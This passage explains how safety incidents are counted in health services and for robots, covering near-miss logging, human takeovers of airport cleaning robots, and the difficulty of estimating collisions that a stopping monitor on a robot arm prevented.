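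Health services collect reports of minor incidents as well as serious ones. Staff in the English National Health Service report over 2 million safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000 cause moderate or severe harm or death. That gives investigators about 40 lesser events to learn from for every serious one. Minor incidents with robots are often known only to the people who dealt with them. During six hours of filming cleaning robots at an airport, *Walking with Robots* (2026) documented events that passengers would have had no reason to report: staff took over a robot by hand, and there was a call to the manufacturer about a robot that was not working properly.

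Accidents prevented by a supervisor are the hardest to count, because a successful stop looks like an ordinary pause. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends logging near misses, unexpected stops, human corrections, and both the proposed and the executed action. It warns that there may be no recorded harm because of little use, cautious operators, incomplete reports or chance.

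Such logs would still need interpretation. Suppose a monitor stops an arm 200 times in a month, and a simulation based on the recorded positions and speeds shows that the arm would otherwise have hit someone 4 times. The monitor may have prevented 4 collisions, but the simulation depends on an assumption about what each person would have done next, and someone who saw the arm coming might have stepped back.
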